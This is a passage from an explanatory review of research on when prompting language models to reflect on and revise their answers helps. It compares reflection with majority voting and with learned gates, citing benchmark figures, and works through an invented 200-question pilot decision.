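Most users have neither, so Li and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. If all four answers to the question about Miller's wife are "American", the user should leave the answer alone. If two are "American", one is "British" and one is "English", reflection may help, especially if the question is hard.

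These are reasonable suggestions, but Li and colleagues did not test them as a complete policy on new questions. Sampling also requires extra model calls. Once the user has several answers, taking a majority vote needs no more calls, so reflection is worth adding only if it gives better results than the vote.

Agreement is also an imperfect sign of accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models get larger, inconsistent errors become much rarer, but consistent errors stay about as common or increase. All four types of error detector tested were poor at catching consistent errors. These errors often differed between models, so using a second model to check the first worked better.

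Popular misconceptions are likely to make a model repeat the same wrong answer. If a model has learned that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, it may say so in all four samples, and under the guidelines the answer would not be reviewed. This could rule out reflection on some of the TruthfulQA answers that most need correcting. The guidelines could also lead to a review that doesn't help, when a model gives four different guesses because it never learned the fact.

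*HeavySkill* (2026) provides some support for focusing reflection on uncertain questions. A model sampled 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions, then reasoned further with those answers in its prompt. This beat majority voting overall. When more than half of the samples were right, the final answer was right over 98% of the time, so the substantial room for correction was on questions where fewer than half were right. The extra reasoning takes more compute than voting on the same 16 samples.

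### Training a gate

A gate can also learn from past reviews. Zhang tested this on 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks, for a total of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Besides BoolQ and GSM8K, the study used Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. The training has four steps:

1. The model answers and then revises a set of labelled questions, which shows where revision helped and where it did harm.
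2. A program records features of each first answer, such as the probabilities of its tokens, its length, how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no", and whether it contains a readable final answer.
3. A classifier learns to predict help and harm from these features. Its predictions on questions left out of its training determine the threshold for running a review.
4. The gate applies that threshold to new questions, without access to the correct answers.

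Zhang also had a selector choose one of the three policies for each combination. It didn't always choose the one that turned out best.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Always revising lowered accuracy | Selector chose never / always / gate | Chosen policy did worse than never revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 1 / 3 / 24 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 6 / 11 / 11 | 3 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 / 8 / 15 | 4 |

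The clearest success was Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Its first answers were 80.8% accurate. Always revising them lowered accuracy to 72.3%, but using the gate raised it to 86.0%. According to a separate summary, the gate let through 276 corrections and 106 corruptions. If these counts cover the full set of 3,270 questions, the net gain is 5.2 points, which matches the reported increase.

On Corr2Cause, the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B failed completely. Revision raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy with the gate stayed at 56.1%.

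That 27.6-point gain may have come from the review prompt pushing Qwen3-Coder towards "no", rather than from better causal reasoning. The prompt told models to correct an answer that the premises didn't justify. Three other models all scored exactly 84.77% with their first answers, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question, probably "no". Qwen3-Coder's revised score is still slightly below theirs.

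The gates' median gain over never revising was only 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause. They beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause.

Even these gains are uncertain. Zhang could not match every result to the saved configuration that produced it, so some gates' thresholds may have been tuned on the same questions used to test them. Zhang therefore calls the gate results exploratory.

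Answer formats can also distort scores. Devstral-2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ after revision, far worse than guessing on yes/no questions. This suggests that the scorer couldn't read many of the revised answers and counted them as wrong. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 40.9% on GSM8K before revision, although Yang and colleagues had measured 95.7%.

### How much a gate can gain

Chen and colleagues (not the Chen who studied steps of mathematical reasoning) tested gates more strictly by keeping the labels of half the questions encrypted until they had fixed the gate's threshold. They tested 25 combinations of model and task, using five models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters.

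The two smallest models changed many answers, but their confidence was too poor a guide to which changes would help. The larger models had more useful confidence scores, but even a perfect rule for deciding when to revise would have beaten the better of always revising and never revising by at most 3.6 points (the highest upper confidence limit).

Only the combination of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and trivia questions looked marginally promising. The gate gained half a point on the held-out questions, but it was not significantly better than reviewing the same number of questions at random.

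Much of the apparent benefit of review came from repairing unreadable answers. The same Qwen3.5 model gained 14.5 points on the MMLU exams after review, but only 0.8 of those points came from questions where both the original and reviewed answers were readable. When the researchers forced the model to give a readable answer based on the reasoning it had already written, the gain from review shrank to 5.3 points. Review may still have helped, or forcing an answer may have given the model another chance.

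A sensible first step is to check whether the answer is complete. In an exploratory test on GSM8K, a smaller Qwen3.5 model left some answers unreadable. Prompting it to continue from "Therefore, my final answer is" recovered the right answer in 63.5% of these cases, compared with 19.2% for two full rounds of review.

### Other uses of the same calls

The fair comparison for reflection is a vote among independent answers that uses the same number of model calls, since those calls could be used for either. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% and voting (self-consistency) scored 88.2%. On 1,319 questions, that gap is nearly four standard errors.

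In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared methods using equal numbers of generated tokens. Qwen2.5 models answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from the harder MATH-500. Self-Refine ran three rounds of critique and revision.

| Model size | Test | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
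| 3 billion | GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3 billion | MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 billion | GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7 billion | MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine used roughly five or six times as many tokens as a single answer and got exactly the same accuracy. In 36 comparisons across all seven methods, no method was reliably better than voting, and methods were reliably worse in ten. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after a correction for the 36 comparisons.

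Mirzaei also compared having the model pick the best of eight samples with taking the most common answer among the same eight. Taking the most common answer was better by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points for the largest, which could be chance. The largest model's pick usually matched the most common answer. When the two differed and one was right, it was usually the most common answer.

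The study also shows how a gate can fail unnoticed. Reflexion retries only if the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled all its answers correct, so the method never reflected, yet it scored fairly well for the compute it used. Recording how often a gate triggers a review would reveal this problem.

These results cover only small models and mathematics. Voting also works only when a program can compare the answers, so it can't be used for essays or summaries.

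Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found similar results for reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. When both methods produced the same number of solutions, independent attempts beat successive revisions on competition mathematics and programming. In mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" also worked better than asking the model to find problems with its answer.

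The main cause seems to be that models explored less when they could see an earlier solution. They reasoned for less time and often repeated the same approach. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer, 147, in two consecutive revisions, with almost the same argument. Prompt length was not the cause, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't lower Gemini's accuracy. However, comparing equal numbers of solutions doesn't equalize compute, because the revisions would have used less of it with their shorter reasoning.

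*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the opposite. At equal token budgets, successive refinement beat parallel voting in 43 of 45 comparisons, by up to 46.7 points. But the study limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, and Zhou and colleagues found that a reasoning model kept improving on similar problems up to about 12,000 tokens. An independent attempt that reaches the limit before finishing is wasted, while a refinement can continue from where the previous attempt stopped. Much of refinement's advantage may therefore come from finishing the reasoning.

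Some of Sharma and Chopra's figures also conflict. With six attempts on AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-120B scores 66.7% with refinement in one table but at most 56.7% in another. The lower figure would only tie with the parallel score.

*Reflective Confidence* (2025) corrects the model while it is still reasoning. With this method, Qwen3-8B reached 83.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for self-consistency using similar compute. The gain is encouraging but amounts to only four questions.

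A newer result for the same model is less favourable to reflection. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one review moved the model's average score from 50.0 to 50.1, while a vote over 64 samples raised it to 52.2. The vote used far more compute than the review, though, and 64 samples is a lot for a gain of 2.2 points.

### A decision from 200 questions

A small pilot can largely settle whether to ask for reflection in a particular use. In an invented example, a team has 200 labelled questions typical of its users. It collects a first answer to each, has the model review every answer, and counts the outcomes.

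| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 138 | 12 |
| Wrong at first | 22 | 28 |

Accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, a net gain of 10 questions. The uncertainty depends mainly on the 34 answers whose grade changed:

standard error = √(22 + 12 − 10² / 200) ≈ 5.8 questions, or 2.9 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 10.7. Always revising looks promising, but the pilot doesn't establish that it helps. The team would need about 525 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain, if answers changed at the same rate as in the pilot.

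Next, the team samples two more answers to each question. The three answers match on 120 questions and differ on the other 80. The team can then test two more policies: a majority vote and a gate that runs the review only when the answers differ. The last column gives the net value if one corruption cancels out three corrections.

| Policy | Calls | Corrected | Corrupted | Right answers | Net value at triple cost |
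|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 200 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Always revise | 600 | 22 | 12 | 160 | −14 |
| Majority vote | 600 | 19 | 6 | 163 | +1 |
| Revise on disagreement | 760 | 20 | 5 | 165 | +5 |

If corrections and corruptions matter equally, the team should choose the vote. It scores 6.5 points higher than never revising, with a confidence interval of about 1.7 to 11.3. The gate gets two more questions right than the vote, but that could easily be chance, and it needs 160 more calls.

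A corruption can do more harm than a correction does good if the new errors are harder to notice. For instance, the wrong first answers may mostly be blanks that a clerk would catch, while the corrupted answers look plausible and reach customers. Always revising is worthwhile only if the harm from a corruption is less than 22 / 12, or about 1.8, times the benefit of a correction.

At triple cost, always revising does worse than keeping the first answers. The gate's net value is +5 with a standard error of about 8, which is not good evidence that it is better than never revising. The team should keep the first answers, which need a third as many calls as the vote, unless a larger pilot shows a clear benefit.

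Zhang's version of this calculation also subtracts a penalty for the extra computation. In the experiments, Zhang gives corrections and corruptions equal weight and sets this penalty to zero.

If the team searches the pilot for a better rule for when to ask for reflection, some useless rules will look good by chance, because only 34 grades changed. Reitich compared six features of GSM8K questions to decide when a model should choose between two candidate answers. The number of sentences worked best, which led to a rule of skipping that step on questions with six or more sentences. Reitich picked that feature after seeing all the results, so the rule is still exploratory. The team should test any rule it finds this way on new questions, and repeat the pilot if the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.
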